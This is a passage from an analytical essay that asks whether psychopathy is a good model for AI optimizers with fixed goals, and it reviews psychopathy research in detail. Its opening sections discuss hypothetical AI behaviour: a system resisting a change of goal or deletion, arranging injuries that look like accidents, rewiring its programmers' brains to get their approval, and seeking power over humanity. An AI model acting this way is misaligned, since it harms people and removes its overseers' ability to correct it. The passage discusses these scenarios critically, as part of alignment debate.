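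The comparison can therefore make AI seem less dangerous as well as more sinister. One reader of the LessWrong essay suggested that a psychopathic AI would soon stop mistreating people because psychopaths have short attention spans, but the cheesecake eater would not stop. People often manage ruthless colleagues by appealing to their vanity or fear of disgrace. The ten-unit machine has neither, and a threat would affect it only if the threat concerned its output.

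Nerantzi could accept nearly all of this. She bases her comparison on the moral emotions that psychopaths and machines both lack, so it does not imply that machines are cruel or proud. Readers may still picture cruelty when they see the word "psychopath", but it would take a survey to find out whether they do.

The objection is also weaker for systems that learn from people. The paperclip and cheesecake stories show at most that a capable mind without human drives is possible. Yudkowsky and Soares give a real but narrow example, the chess program Stockfish, which beats the best human players without enjoying chess. These examples don't show that a language model trained on human text will lack human drives or habits that resemble them. Such a model has learned from a lot of writing about pride and cruelty, and it could reproduce either. In *Anthropomorphism and Mechanomorphism*, Yudkowsky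 and Soares themselves warn against thinking of AI as either human or a "mere machine".

### Will capable AI have one fixed goal?

In 2008, the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro predicted that AIs would behave "like human sociopaths in their pursuit of resources" unless they had explicit goals to the contrary. In *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, Loosemore (2014) called this imagined machine the "Gobbling Psychopath" and argued that it is incoherent.

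Loosemore criticizes a logic-based design that treats its own conclusions as final, an assumption he calls the "Doctrine of Logical Infallibility". Suppose programmers tell such a machine to maximize human happiness, and it decides to put everybody on a dopamine drip. The programmers object that this is not what they meant. A superintelligent machine would know that its concepts are vague, that its probabilities may be wrong and that its design may contain mistakes. Loosemore argues that it could not know all this and still dismiss the objection. It would notice the contradiction and redesign itself, probably as a system that balances many weak constraints against one another, so that no single badly worded goal could ruin everything. He thinks human brains work this way, and neural networks are closer to it than logic-based programs are.

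This argument conflates mistakes about facts with mistakes in the objective. A machine that has its facts wrong has a reason to listen to its programmers, because better information helps it score higher. The ten-unit machine has its facts right, and it can know exactly what its designers wanted without having any reason to act on it. Yudkowsky, whom Loosemore quotes, says that critics imagine a "ghost-in-the-machine" that reads its own code and decides to do the right thing instead.

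Loosemore's argument about checking with the programmers is stronger. Yudkowsky worried that a machine designed to satisfy its programmers might rewire their brains to make them approve. Loosemore asks why it would do this before consulting them if its instructions were to consult them first. He has a point, since the machine's reason to rewire them comes from a bonus for their approval, which is different from a rule that blocks every action until they agree. But his preferred design doesn't guarantee good behaviour, because he counts the world's roughly seven billion human beings as existing examples of it, and some of them are psychopaths.

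Other critics call fixed-goal maximizers "fanatical" and argue that training would eliminate them. An AI that makes red paint and improves by trial and error might discover that cutting off a security guard's arm produces more red liquid. Its owners would then shut it down, ending that line of development. The more people a system hurts, the more likely somebody is to delete it. Killing everyone might bring a huge reward, but a system that improves in small steps would first have to commit lesser crimes, which would get it deleted. Ordinary upgrades are also dangerous for a fanatical system. If the owners decide to switch to blue paint, a system whose only goal is red paint has to resist and will probably be caught, while one with looser goals accepts the change and gets more computing power.

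The argument assumes that AI improves gradually, that taking over the world is hard and that people punish the harm AI does. It is much less reassuring about harm that people don't notice. Its proponents admit that trial and error would reward a system for arranging injuries that look like accidents, and that an unscrupulous owner might protect a system that made him rich. The evolutionary account of psychopathy is also a reason for caution. On that account, exploiters stayed rare but never disappeared, even though human groups have presumably punished them for a very long time.

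*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) questions the claim that AI systems with almost any goal will seek power. Power may well help an agent achieve most goals, but that doesn't mean most agents will pursue it, let alone far enough to disempower humanity permanently. Thorstad says money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law.

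Thorstad then turns to the best-known formal argument, which Alexander Turner and colleagues published in 2021. They count the ways an agent's values could be distributed over possible states of the world. In a simplified version, an agent will settle permanently in whichever of ten states it values most, and one of the ten is being shut down. If its ten values are shuffled at random among the states, shutdown gets the highest value only one time in ten, so most such agents would avoid it.

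Thorstad replies by replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that an agent can never leave and in which it does something harmless, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland has 91 states and there are nine others, randomly shuffling an agent's values among the states will put the highest value in Dreamland 91 times in 100. By the same reasoning, most agents would go there and count sheep. One could object that a sensible agent would see little difference between 91 ways of counting sheep, but then we can no longer predict much about what agents will do from the number of states. Thorstad adds that agents don't get their values by shuffling. He would much rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. Swapping those two values would make him a robber, but we can't infer much from that about how likely he was to become one.

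This is a good reason not to treat the theorem as a forecast, but it doesn't show that the fixed-objective optimizer is any safer. Thorstad's bank example depends on his other values holding him back. The ten-unit machine has no such values, and a very callous person presumably has fewer than most. Thorstad mainly disagrees with people who fear AI about whether capable systems will lack such values, and he claims only that the leading arguments don't establish that they will. Part of his evidence is a conversation in which GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, rejected the idea of giving everyone tumours to speed up cancer research. A model's replies in conversation are weak evidence of what it will do when it has a task and the tools to finish it.

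Developers may also have a choice about what to build. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, a response to Yudkowsky and Soares, agrees that alien motives would be dangerous in a system that pushed extremely hard toward long-term goals. But it argues that nobody needs to build such a system, and it treats AI of intermediate ability as less of a concern.

Byrnes expects somebody to build one anyway. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, he points to a "quadrillion-dollar market" for AI that can found new sciences and industries, which he thinks only ruthless search can produce. He also doubts that the good behaviour of language models is much evidence of how such a system would behave. He compares the inference to expecting a frogfish to resemble a human because both are animals. If he is right, GPT-4o's answer about the tumours gives little reassurance about such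 a system. But bad behaviour by language models would be poor evidence for his prediction too, and he concedes that there is no evidence of this type either way.

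## The case that psychopathy research cannot support the comparison

In *Psychopathy Unmasked* (2025), Rasmus Rosenberg Larsen, a philosopher of science at the University of Toronto, argues that researchers have tested the standard picture of the psychopath for decades and never confirmed it. According to him, people diagnosed with psychopathy are not meaningfully more violent than other offenders and don't reliably lack empathy or impulse control. He did much of the underlying work with Jarkko Jalava and Stephanie Griffiths of Okanagan College in Canada. They are mainly concerned with how courts and parole boards use the diagnosis, but their work also challenges the assumption, shared by Nerantzi and most of her critics, that psychologists know roughly what psychopathic people are like. If Larsen and his colleagues are right, an engineer who consults psychopathy research is learning about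 a condition that may not exist.

In an interview with UChicago News, Larsen listed five claims that he says researchers have presented as evidence-based since the 1990s: that psychopaths are extraordinarily dangerous, that they are untreatable, that they lack some moral capacity such as empathy, that their condition has a basis in the brain, and that scientists have a good explanation of it. He thinks all five have failed. In his view, the PCL-R doesn't measure anything the way a thermometer does. Trained raters can use it to pick out people with a given set of traits, but those people need not have anything else in common.

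When Larsen reread the 15 case histories on which Hervey Cleckley built the modern idea of psychopathy, he saw traumatized veterans, people with addictions, and women who had merely broken the social rules of the American South. Larsen suspects that psychopathy will go the way of multiple personality disorder, which Cleckley also helped popularize, through a patient known as Eve.

### Brain scans

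Jalava, Griffiths and colleagues (2021), in *Is the Psychopathic Brain an Artifact of Coding Bias?*, compared review articles about psychopathic brains with the studies they summarize. The team found 38 studies that had used MRI scans to look for links between brain structure and scores on the PCL-R or its short version. Of the 791 results in those studies, 507 (64 percent) were null, meaning they showed no statistically significant difference or correlation. In 45 reviews of this research, the team found 1,001 mentioned results, of which only 90 (9 percent) were null.

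The mismatch was even larger for the amygdala, a brain region involved in emotion and central to several theories of psychopathy. Of the 13 amygdala results in the original studies, six were null, four showed a smaller amygdala, one showed a larger one, and two showed other differences. The reviews mentioned amygdala results 116 times, and three of those mentions reported a null result. Larsen adds in *The Neuroscience of Psychopathy Has a Spin Problem* that 19 of the 45 reviews reported no null results at all. He can't say whether the reviewers were trying to make the field look better than it was or had made honest mistakes.

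One of the 45 was *A Systematic Literature Review of Neuroimaging of Psychopathic Traits*, by Johanson, Vaurio and colleagues (2020). They reviewed 118 imaging studies and concluded that abnormalities in the brain's limbic and paralimbic systems appear to be associated with core psychopathic features. Jalava and colleagues counted 81 structural results in that review, 78 of them positive. Johanson and colleagues did acknowledge that the findings were mixed and that the field had reached no consensus.

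*Psychopathy and medial frontal cortex* (Deming, Griffiths and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 101 studies of brain structure and activity in a region to which several theories attribute psychopathic people's poor decisions and lack of empathy. Of the 1,573 tests in these studies, 85 percent found no significant effect. The significant results on brain activity were scattered widely across the region. An earlier meta-analysis by two members of the team, Philip Deming and Michael Koenigs, had linked psychopathy to an underactive area in this region and an overactive one next to it. Another group had found the second area to be underactive.

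These counts don't show that psychopathic people have ordinary brains. If psychopathy were unrelated to the brain, about 5 percent of the tests should have been significant by chance, at the usual threshold. Instead, 36 percent were significant for brain structure and 15 percent for the medial frontal cortex. Selective publication could explain some of the excess, and so could drug use, medication and head injuries, which Larsen suggests as alternative explanations. Nearly half of the positive structural results also came from a single study. But small studies often miss real effects, and Deming and colleagues found slightly fewer null results in the larger ones, as one would expect if there were a weak effect. Even so, a weak and inconsistent association is much less than the known abnormality that experts have described to courts.

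The null results from brain scans do little to weaken the comparison with AI, because a mechanism that people and programs share could not depend on brain anatomy. The results matter more to anyone who cites brain scans as proof that part of a psychopathic person's brain is broken.

### Danger and treatment

To illustrate his point about danger, Larsen imagines releasing two groups of offenders, one above the PCL-R threshold of 30 and one below it, and calling them back after five years. Everyone who has committed a crime in the meantime puts on a red T-shirt. He says the psychopathic group would have slightly more red T-shirts, but the difference would be too small to see. *False-Positives in Psychopathy Assessment* (Larsen, 2018) cites a large 2010 meta-analysis that found no significant relationship between psychopathic personality traits and violence, although the link with crime in general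 was moderate.

Ava Green (2026), a forensic psychologist at City St George's, University of London, replies that the PCL-R does help to identify people who will reoffend or break prison rules. The disagreement is smaller than it sounds, since Larsen accepts that there is some difference and mainly argues that ordinary risk-assessment tools predict better. Some of the PCL-R's success comes from predicting future crime from past crime, because several of its items concern a person's criminal record. That is useful to a parole board, but it doesn't support the idea that charm and shallow emotion, the traits Nerantzi's argument is about, make people dangerous.

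*Psychopathy Treatment and the Stigma of Yesterday's Research* (Larsen, 2019) traces the long-held belief that psychopaths are untreatable to older research. By 2002, the psychologist Randall Salekin had reviewed the evidence and found little support for that belief. Larsen goes further and says that psychopathic offenders benefit from treatment in exactly the same way as everyone else. This is harder to establish than a lack of good evidence that treatment fails.

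A fixed-objective optimizer never revises its objective U, so its natural human counterpart would be a psychopath whom treatment cannot change. If treatment changes psychopathic offenders about as much as it changes other offenders, they are less fixed than the machine, at least in how they behave. But they may still want the same things and have found safer ways to get them.

### Can psychopaths tell moral rules from conventions?

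Cleckley compared the psychopath to a colour-blind person who can repeat the words for colours without seeing them. In 1995 the psychologist James Blair seemed to have found experimental evidence of something similar, using a task designed for children. As Levy (2014) explains in *Psychopaths and blame*, children as young as three say that talking in class is fine if the teacher allows it, but that hitting another child is wrong even if the teacher allows it. They treat the rule against talking as a convention, which an authority can change, and the rule against hitting as a moral one.

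*Morality, Risk-Taking and Psychopathic Tendencies* reports that Blair's participants were psychiatric-hospital patients whom the law classed as having "Psychopathic Disorder". They had trouble distinguishing moral rules from conventional ones, but they tended to say that nothing was acceptable, whoever permitted it. One might expect a person blind to morality to say instead that hitting is fine with the teacher's permission. One explanation was that the patients lacked empathy, and so did not see a victim's suffering as a reason that no authority could override. But patients who hope to be released have an obvious motive for condemning everything, and the sample was small.

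Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl (2012), in *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?*, gave 109 prisoners the task in a forced-choice format, chosen to make strategic answers less useful. Total psychopathy scores did not predict the prisoners' performance, but IQ and some narrower groups of psychopathic traits did. They concluded that there was not enough evidence to say that psychopathic people cannot know what is morally wrong. Dolan and Fullam (2010) had already found that adolescent offenders with high (45), medium (31) and low (39) psychopathy scores did not differ on the standard version of the task.

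Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld (2016), in *Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass?*, asked more broadly whether psychopathic people make unusual moral judgments. They combined 23 studies with a total of 4,376 participants. None contributed results from the moral/conventional task. Some used sacrificial dilemmas, such as whether to push a heavy man off a footbridge to stop a train that will otherwise kill five people. Others asked participants to rank reasons, for example for and against stealing a drug to save a dying wife. The overall correlation between psychopathy and atypical judgment was 0.14, so psychopathy accounted for about 2 percent of the variation in people's answers. In the unpublished studies, the correlation was 0.03.

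Even this small correlation is hard to interpret. Marshall and colleagues counted willingness to push the man as atypical, but many utilitarian philosophers would push him too. The ten-unit machine would push him only if doing so raised output, so a person's answer is weak evidence of how closely they resemble it. Also, most participants were students or members of the public, and only 413 of the 4,376 came from forensic or psychiatric samples.

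*Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm* (2015) defends the older view. Standard dilemmas test abstract principles, which people may apply from general knowledge without feeling anything. When the researchers asked about frightening people separately from physically hurting them, they did find an effect of psychopathy. Their participants came from the community rather than prison.

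Marshall and colleagues also suggest that psychopathic people may understand moral principles but not care enough to act on them. Their second meta-analysis gives this some support. In studies that asked which considerations matter when deciding whether something is wrong, people with higher psychopathy scores gave less weight to harm, with a correlation of -0.26. But they also gave less weight to fairness, authority and purity. Most of the studies also measured psychopathy with questionnaires, and people who report callousness on one questionnaire will probably report it on another. *Beyond Trolleyology* (2024) describes a study in which American online workers judged either what they personally found acceptable or what society would accept. Its results suggest that people high in psychopathy differ somewhat in both respects.

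The comparison with AI may be better off without Blair's finding. A machine that can know exactly what its designers wanted and still maximize x is more like a person who knows the rules and doesn't care than like Cleckley's colour-blind psychopath. But passing a test of moral knowledge is not evidence of indifference, because people with an ordinary conscience pass it too, so evidence that psychopathic people don't care has to come from somewhere else.

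### Why the findings are so inconsistent

A large part of the problem is how these studies chose their participants. Green points out that researchers built general tests from early research, much of which used male offenders. Prison studies also tend to compare psychopathic prisoners with other prisoners, who may be more callous than the average person. If the two groups score the same on a test, both could be normal or both unusual. Studies of students avoid this problem but include few people with severe traits.

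Outside prisons, researchers mostly rely on self-report questionnaires. Lying and manipulation are supposed to be part of psychopathy, so the most psychopathic people may give the least reliable answers. The PCL-R partly avoids this problem because the rater also reads the case files. Anonymous volunteers have less reason to lie than prisoners do, but they may still not recognize their own coldness.

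Researchers also put very different people in the same group. Larsen notes that studies typically include people who score anywhere from 20 to 40. Even two people with the same score may have very different traits. One prisoner could score 26 with 16 out of 16 for interpersonal-affective traits and 10 out of 20 for impulsive-antisocial traits, while another could score 26 with 6 and 20. Marshall and colleagues describe a prison study in which psychopathic inmates with low anxiety showed the clearest tendency to endorse direct physical harm for the greater good. Ignoring anxiety would have made that tendency harder to detect.

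Mixing different types of psychopathic people in one group can cause most studies to miss a real deficit. Suppose people of one type score 0.6 standard deviations below other prisoners on some test, which is a fairly large deficit. A study with 25 people in each group would detect it slightly more than half the time. If only half of the psychopathic group were of that type and the rest scored the same as other prisoners, the average deficit would shrink to 0.3 standard deviations, and the same study would detect it less than one time in five.

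This defence can excuse any null result, because a researcher who finds no effect can always say the sample contained too few true psychopaths. To make the claim testable, researchers have to specify in advance which people should show the deficit, and accept the result if those people don't.

Larsen once favoured such a defence. In 2018 he proposed stricter rules for deciding who belongs in a psychopathy study. Larsen (2020), in *Are psychopaths moral-psychologically impaired?*, argued that researchers had been bound to fail because they were looking for a total absence of emotion, and that they should look for a partial deficit instead. He cited weak to moderate evidence that diagnosed psychopaths differ emotionally from other people. By 2025 he was proposing that psychopathy does not exist. His 2020 position fits the numbers above better than his current claim that group comparisons find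 no differences.

### Green's defence of the concept

Green accepts that the results are inconsistent and that, in a recent review, 89 percent of tests failed to link psychopathic traits to lower empathy. She attributes this to the tests, because someone looking at photographs of faces in a laboratory has nothing to gain by ignoring what the faces show. The same person might read a colleague's distress equally well but disregard it when a promotion is at stake. She suggests that psychopathic people may have some basic empathy and be able to switch it off when that suits them, which is close to the LessWrong essay's idea of optional perspective-taking.

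This is plausible, and researchers could test it by giving participants something to gain from another person's distress. Until they do, it is only a possible reason the evidence is missing, not a substitute for that evidence. It also leaves a problem with the PCL-R unresolved. Lack of empathy is one of the 20 items, so some people receive points for it from a trained rater and then do about as well as everyone else on tests of empathy. Either the tests miss something the rater noticed, or the rater inferred a lack of empathy from a record of cruelty.

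Green also argues that psychopathic traits lie on a continuum, so researchers who look for sharp differences between groups will be disappointed. She is probably right about the continuum, but it doesn't fully explain the weak findings. A correlation can detect a gradual relationship without dividing people into groups, and the one Marshall and colleagues found was still only 0.14.

### The category and the traits

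Doctors used to diagnose "dropsy", a swelling from excess fluid. They stopped treating it as a single disease once they understood that failing hearts, kidneys and livers can all cause it. The swelling was still real, and doctors could measure it without assuming that it was one disease.

Psychopathy may be a similar case. There is good reason to doubt that everyone above a PCL-R threshold has the same underlying condition, because the threshold is a convention, the two groups of traits are only loosely related, and nobody has found a consistent abnormality in the brain. Findings about callousness or impulsivity could still be sound, however. Rejecting them all would require evidence against each trait's findings, and the evidence so far points more often to small effects than to none.

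The comparison can hold even if psychopathy is not a valid category. Byrnes needs only a few people who are both capable and ruthless, and they would exist whether or not psychologists had a name for them. Nerantzi needs people who plan well and feel little guilt, and she could describe them without using the word "psychopath". But she would still need evidence that they really lack the moral emotions, rather than merely behaving as if they lack them.

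The LessWrong essay depends most heavily on the research because it takes its design rules from particular experiments on perspective-taking and punishment. Those experiments have to be right, and the effects have to be large enough to explain how psychopathic people behave. A correlation of 0.14 would be too small. With that correlation, a guess that someone above average in psychopathy is also above average in atypical moral judgment would be right about 54 percent of the time. That is barely better than a coin toss, even for predictions about people rather than machines.

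## Goal fixation: whether psychopathic people pursue goals as an optimizer does

In some of the best-known experiments on psychopathy, people keep chasing a reward after their losses begin to exceed their gains. This behaviour looks like the closest thing in psychopathy research to a fixed-objective optimizer. The LessWrong essay treated it as a by-product of weak learning from punishment, but the psychologists who ran the experiments explain it with their response modulation hypothesis.

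### The response modulation hypothesis

Response modulation means noticing information outside one's current goal and adjusting behaviour to it. A driver who is late for a meeting does this when slowing down for a child near the kerb. Joseph Newman, a psychologist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, and his colleagues have argued since the 1980s that psychopathic people are bad at this.

The early version of the hypothesis concerned what happens after a setback. It builds on a model by the psychologist Jeffrey Gray, which Arnett, Smith and Newman (1997) reproduce. In Gray's model, one brain system drives people towards rewards, another makes them stop when punishment threatens, and both feed a general arousal that adds vigour to whatever the person does next. Newman's account then runs as follows:

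1. A person sees a chance of a reward and settles into a way of getting it.
2. Something unpleasant happens, such as a loss, and the person's arousal rises.
3. Most people pause to work out what went wrong. Psychopathic people tend not to, and the extra arousal may even speed them up.
4. Without the pause, they don't connect the loss with what they did just before it, so they do it again.

Newman's group later placed the problem at an earlier stage of processing. *The interplay of attention and emotion* (Larson, Baskin-Sommers and colleagues, 2013) describes an "attention bottleneck". Everyone has trouble taking in several streams of information at once, but in psychopathic people, concentrating on a goal supposedly shuts out nearly everything irrelevant to it. This would help them ignore distractions, but it would also make them overlook threats, even though they could feel fear if they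 noticed them.

Neither version assumes that psychopathic people have unusual values. Someone could want the same things other people want and still fail to notice that their way of pursuing them had stopped working.

### A card game with worsening odds

Newman, Patterson and Kosson tested the early version in 1987 with a computerized card game. *Perseveración de respuesta y psicopatía subclínica* (Ribes Guardiola, Poy Gil and colleagues, 2015) describes the design and uses an adapted version. The pack has 100 cards. Before each card, the player chooses whether to play it or quit for good. The player gains a coin for each winning card and loses one for each losing card. Nine of the first ten cards win, eight of the next ten, and so on down to none of the last ten.

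If p is the chance of winning, the average gain from playing a card is

$$p \times 1 - (1-p) \times 1 = 2p - 1$$

coins, which is positive only while p is above one half. Adding up the wins and losses gives the player's running total.

| Cards played | Wins in the latest ten | Coins gained so far |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 8 |
| 20 | 8 | 14 |
| 30 | 7 | 18 |
| 40 | 6 | 20 |
| 50 | 5 | 20 |
| 60 | 4 | 18 |
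| 70 | 3 | 14 |
| 80 | 2 | 8 |
| 90 | 1 | 0 |
| 100 | 0 | −10 |

A player who knew the odds and cared only about money would stop after 40 or 50 cards, 20 coins ahead. In a 1987 experiment, psychopathic prisoners played more cards than other prisoners and ended with less money. When the experimenters imposed a five-second pause after each card, the difference between the groups disappeared. Newman and his colleagues concluded that the pause helped psychopathic players take the result of each card into account.

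If the players wanted money, those who carried on too long were failing at their own goal. But they had to work out the odds as they played, and a person can get this wrong without being fixated on anything. For example, a player who judges the game by their whole record may pay attention to every loss but give too much weight to old wins. After 70 cards, they have won 42 times, or 60 percent, so the game still looks favourable. Their record doesn't fall to 50 percent until card 90.

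The effect of the pause makes this explanation less likely, since volunteers learn nothing new about the pack by waiting five seconds. The effect doesn't rule out Byrnes's suggestion that psychopathic volunteers may care more about having fun than about winning. A five-second wait after every card makes the game duller, so a person playing for excitement might well quit earlier.

Ribes Guardiola and colleagues also describe a 2007 study of prisoners, which several of these researchers worked on, that measured how long players took to think. Psychopathic prisoners again played more cards and won less. But the players who played longest were quick after both wins and losses, so they seemed to be hasty in general rather than unresponsive to losses. The impulsive-antisocial traits predicted poor play, especially the impulsivity and irresponsibility facet. Other researchers have seen the same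 persistence in pathological gamblers, aggressive children and juvenile delinquents, but a study of women in institutions did not find it.

Ribes Guardiola and colleagues gave the game to 80 male students and kept 62 in the analysis. Overall psychopathy scores did not predict how many cards the students played. Only a subscale for carefree lack of planning did, and it accounted for about 12 percent of the variation.

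The card game is hard to use as evidence about cold, calculating people, because the players who ignore the worsening odds seem to be the impulsive ones. The subclinical psychopaths in Nerantzi's argument are only mildly impulsive.

### Fear that depends on where attention is

People blink harder at a sudden noise when they expect an electric shock, and psychologists use the difference to measure fear. *Specifying the Attentional Selection That Moderates the Fearlessness of Psychopathic Offenders* (Baskin-Sommers, Curtin and Newman, 2011) used this measure to test the attention bottleneck more precisely in 87 prisoners whom the researchers had assessed with the PCL-R.

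Larson and colleagues later used the same task and described it in detail. On each trial, the prisoner saw a coloured box and a letter, one appearing a fifth of a second before the other. A red box meant a shock might follow, and a green box meant none would. In some blocks, the prisoner had to report the colour of the box, which kept his attention on the threat. In others, he had to report whether the letter was upper or lower case. The two instructions and two orders of appearance made four conditions.

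Psychopathic people showed a weak startle in only one of the four conditions, in which they had to report the letter and the letter came before the box. They were already concentrating on the letter when the box appeared. When they had to watch for the threat, their startle was normal. If they simply lacked fear, their startle should have been weak in all four conditions.

However, when the box came first but the letter was what mattered, prisoners with both high psychopathy scores and good working memory also showed a reduced startle. Baskin-Sommers and colleagues suggest that these men could hold the letter task in mind well enough to ignore the threat. This result is a little closer to the picture of a capable person who ignores whatever doesn't serve the goal.

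Larson and colleagues repeated the task in a brain scanner with 24 psychopathic and 25 non-psychopathic prisoners. The psychopathic group had less amygdala activity only in the condition where the startle had been weak. In that condition they also had more activity in a part of the prefrontal cortex involved in selective attention. The samples were small, the researchers had to exclude 17 of the 66 men who agreed to take part, and Newman was a member of both teams. But the researchers had predicted which of the four conditions would show the difference, so their result is better evidence than much of the imaging research on psychopathy, which looks like positive results picked out of hundreds of comparisons.

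### How well the hypothesis has held up

*The Response Modulation Hypothesis of Psychopathy* (Smith and Lilienfeld, 2015) combined 94 samples with 7,340 participants in total. The correlation between psychopathy and poor response modulation was 0.20, which is small to medium by the standards of psychology. At that size, someone above average in psychopathy has about a 56 percent chance of also being above average in this weakness. The true correlation may be lower, because Smith and Lilienfeld found signs that studies with positive results were more likely to be published.

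The correlation held for both groups of psychopathic traits, and for both emotional and emotionally neutral tasks. The results on neutral tasks count against the LessWrong essay's idea that goal fixation is only a by-product of weak learning from punishment, because people can apparently show goal fixation when there is no threat to ignore. But Smith and Lilienfeld judged several other well-replicated findings about psychopathy inconsistent with the hypothesis, and they doubted that it could explain psychopathy as a whole.

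Newman and Baskin-Sommers replied that the meta-analysis conflated the theory with the tasks researchers use to test it, and misstated what the theory predicts about those tasks. They also accused it of bias towards the rival view that psychopathic people have little fear. Their point about the tasks is fair, because an average over many different experiments will understate a deficit that appears in only one condition out of four. But proponents of a theory that has changed several times can always reject the tasks that failed to support it. The startle experiment avoided this problem because the team chose the crucial condition beforehand. More experiments like it, preferably by other groups, would do more to settle the dispute than another meta-analysis.

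*Psychopathy and response inhibition*, a meta-analysis by Gillespie, Lee and colleagues (2022), examined a narrower skill, the ability to stop a response. In a go/no-go task, people press a button for most pictures but must hold back for a rare one. In a stop-signal task, they must cancel a press they have already begun. Across 17 studies with 1,394 participants, the correlation between psychopathy and performance was −0.14. Gillespie and colleagues, who had registered their method in advance, concluded that the effect was too small to treat poor inhibition as an obvious hallmark of psychopathy.

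Newer experiments have complicated the evidence. In one, 78 men from New Haven, Connecticut, responded to a coloured circle and a sound that came in quick succession. Men with higher self-reported psychopathy were slower to respond to the second target, relative to their speed on a single target. Both targets mattered equally to the task, so a habit of ignoring irrelevant information cannot fully explain the delay. The effect was small and only just reached statistical significance.

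Another team startled people at different moments after showing them a picture. According to PsyPost's *Brain responses reveal why certain psychopathic traits inhibit empathy*, the results supported the attention theory for some traits and the emotional-deficit theory for others. The strong bottleneck was associated with boldness, particularly in men. Dolan's (2024) *Secondary psychopathic traits linked to faster expansion of visual attention* reports a study in which the more impulsive kind of psychopathic trait was associated with attention that widened faster. This finding is hard to reconcile with a simple account in which psychopathic people have tunnel vision.

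Psychopathic people probably have a weak tendency, under some conditions, to miss information outside the task at hand. But this tendency operates over fractions of a second, or at most the few minutes of a card game, while the psychopath imagined in the comparison with AI pursues a goal for years.

### Plans that last longer than a card game

The PCL-R counts a lack of realistic long-term goals towards psychopathy, so finding that high scorers lack long-term plans would be partly circular. Tests of planning and self-control are more informative.

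*The relationship between psychopathic traits and executive functioning among incarcerated men* (2025) reports results for 811 prisoners, a very large sample for this field. Men with stronger interpersonal traits, such as charm and manipulation, were more fluent and better at suppressing an automatic verbal response, while those with stronger antisocial traits were worse at suppressing it. On a planning test, in which people build towers in as few moves as possible, no trait was significantly related to performance after the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons. The differences were all modest, and no model accounted for more than 7 percent of the variation in any test.

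The charming prisoners therefore had somewhat better control over what they said, but they showed little sign of being better planners. This is roughly what one would expect of good liars, and it is much weaker evidence that they calculate several years ahead.

Researchers who study impulsivity also distinguish acting too quickly from giving too little weight to the future. Gillespie and colleagues cite evidence that the two hardly go together, so a person can be slow to stop a button press and still save for retirement. The usual measure of how people weigh the future is delay discounting, or how much less a reward is worth to someone because they have to wait for it. A common formula is

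$$V = \frac{A}{1 + kD}$$

where A is the amount, D is the delay and k is how steeply the person discounts. Take someone with k = 0.1 per day who can have $60 now or $100 in ten days. The later reward is worth only $50 to them today, so they take the $60. If both rewards are 30 days further off, the $60 is worth $15 and the $100 is worth $20, so they plan to wait. Thirty days later, they will change their mind.

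An optimizer with a fixed objective could be just as impatient. But if it discounted rewards at a constant rate, such as by halving their value for each day of delay, it would never reverse a choice merely because time had passed. Repeatedly abandoning one's own plans is therefore harder to reconcile with a fixed objective than impatience is.

There is little evidence on whether psychopathic people discount delayed rewards steeply. In one comparison using a gambling task, violent offenders with antisocial personality disorder were no more averse to waiting than non-offenders, whether or not they were also psychopathic. The offenders did make worse decisions and fail to learn from punishment cues, even though they deliberated longer. This doesn't fit the idea that haste explains all their bad decisions.

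Psychopathic people seem to have a similar problem with regret. In a gambling study that PsyPost describes, they felt regret when they saw what they could have won, but had trouble learning from it. Baskin-Sommers, one of the researchers, considers their supposed coldness less important than their poor decisions, which are "bad for us and bad for them." An optimizer may also make choices that are terrible for everyone else, but those choices should lower its own score only through bad luck or ignorance.

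Psychopathic people may even be worse at reasoning about risk. In *Psychopaths Are Impaired in Social Exchange and Precautionary Reasoning*, psychopathic prisoners did worse than matched prisoners at working out what they would have to check to find out whether someone had broken a rule. The rules concerned cheating (taking a benefit without meeting its conditions) and precautions (doing something dangerous without protection). Someone who pursued their own interests by careful calculation would benefit from being good at both.

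### Knowing what a partner expects

The best support for seeing psychopathic people as optimizers comes from games played for money. In a trust game, one player invests money, the experimenter multiplies it, and a second player decides how much to give back. A second player who cares only about money and will never meet the investor again should return nothing.

Gong, Brazil and colleagues (2019), in *Psychopathic traits are related to diminished guilt aversion and reduced trustworthiness*, had 63 people play the second role, with the investment multiplied by four. Before deciding, each participant guessed how much the investor expected back. On average, participants thought that investors expected 44 percent of the total, and they returned 36 percent. Gong and colleagues explained the choices with a model of guilt aversion. In its simplest form, the player chooses how much to return so as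 to maximize

$$U = \text{money kept} - \theta \times \text{shortfall}$$

where the shortfall is how far the payment falls below what the investor seemed to expect, and θ is the person's sensitivity to guilt. Suppose there are 20 coins and the investor expects 8. Returning 8 leaves the player with 12. Returning nothing leaves 20 coins minus 8θ of guilt, which is 16 for someone with θ = 0.5 and only 4 for someone with θ = 2. The first person keeps everything and the second pays up.

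People with higher psychopathy scores did not differ noticeably in what they thought the investor expected, but they were less sensitive to guilt, with a correlation of −0.28. They resemble the ten-unit machine after its designers have given bystanders a small weight. That machine can predict well what other people want, but those wants have little influence on what it does.

This is limited evidence. The margin of error for that correlation runs from −0.50 to −0.03, and a second psychopathy questionnaire showed no such relationship. Of the 63 participants, 50 were women from the general population, whereas most research on psychopathy concerns male prisoners. In the first questionnaire, only the part measuring fearlessness and social dominance predicted how much money people actually returned.

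Prisoners are also less selfish than a pure money-maximizer would be. In *Psychopathy and Economic Behavior Among Prison Inmates*, 55 percent of choices in a prisoner's dilemma were cooperative, although a player interested only in money would never cooperate. In a trust game, about two-thirds of second players rewarded the first player's trust. These figures cover all the inmates, so the most psychopathic may have been more selfish. In *Fairness norm violations in anti-social psychopathic offenders in a repeated trust game*, offenders showed more physical arousal than other people before making a selfish choice, but their arousal was not linked to their psychopathy scores.

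### How good is the evidence for successful psychopaths?

Nerantzi can answer much of this by saying she means "successful" psychopaths, who plan well and stay out of prison. But as Gillespie and colleagues explain, the label usually covers anyone with strong psychopathic traits who has not committed crimes or has never been caught. That standard for success is low enough to include both a ruthless, effective executive and an unemployed man who cheats his friends and has avoided arrest by luck.

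If better self-control keeps successful psychopaths out of prison, psychopathic traits should be more strongly linked to poor inhibition among criminals than among other people. Gillespie and colleagues tested for this difference and found no significant one. They had only 17 studies, so they could have missed it, and holding back a button press may have little to do with running a long fraud.

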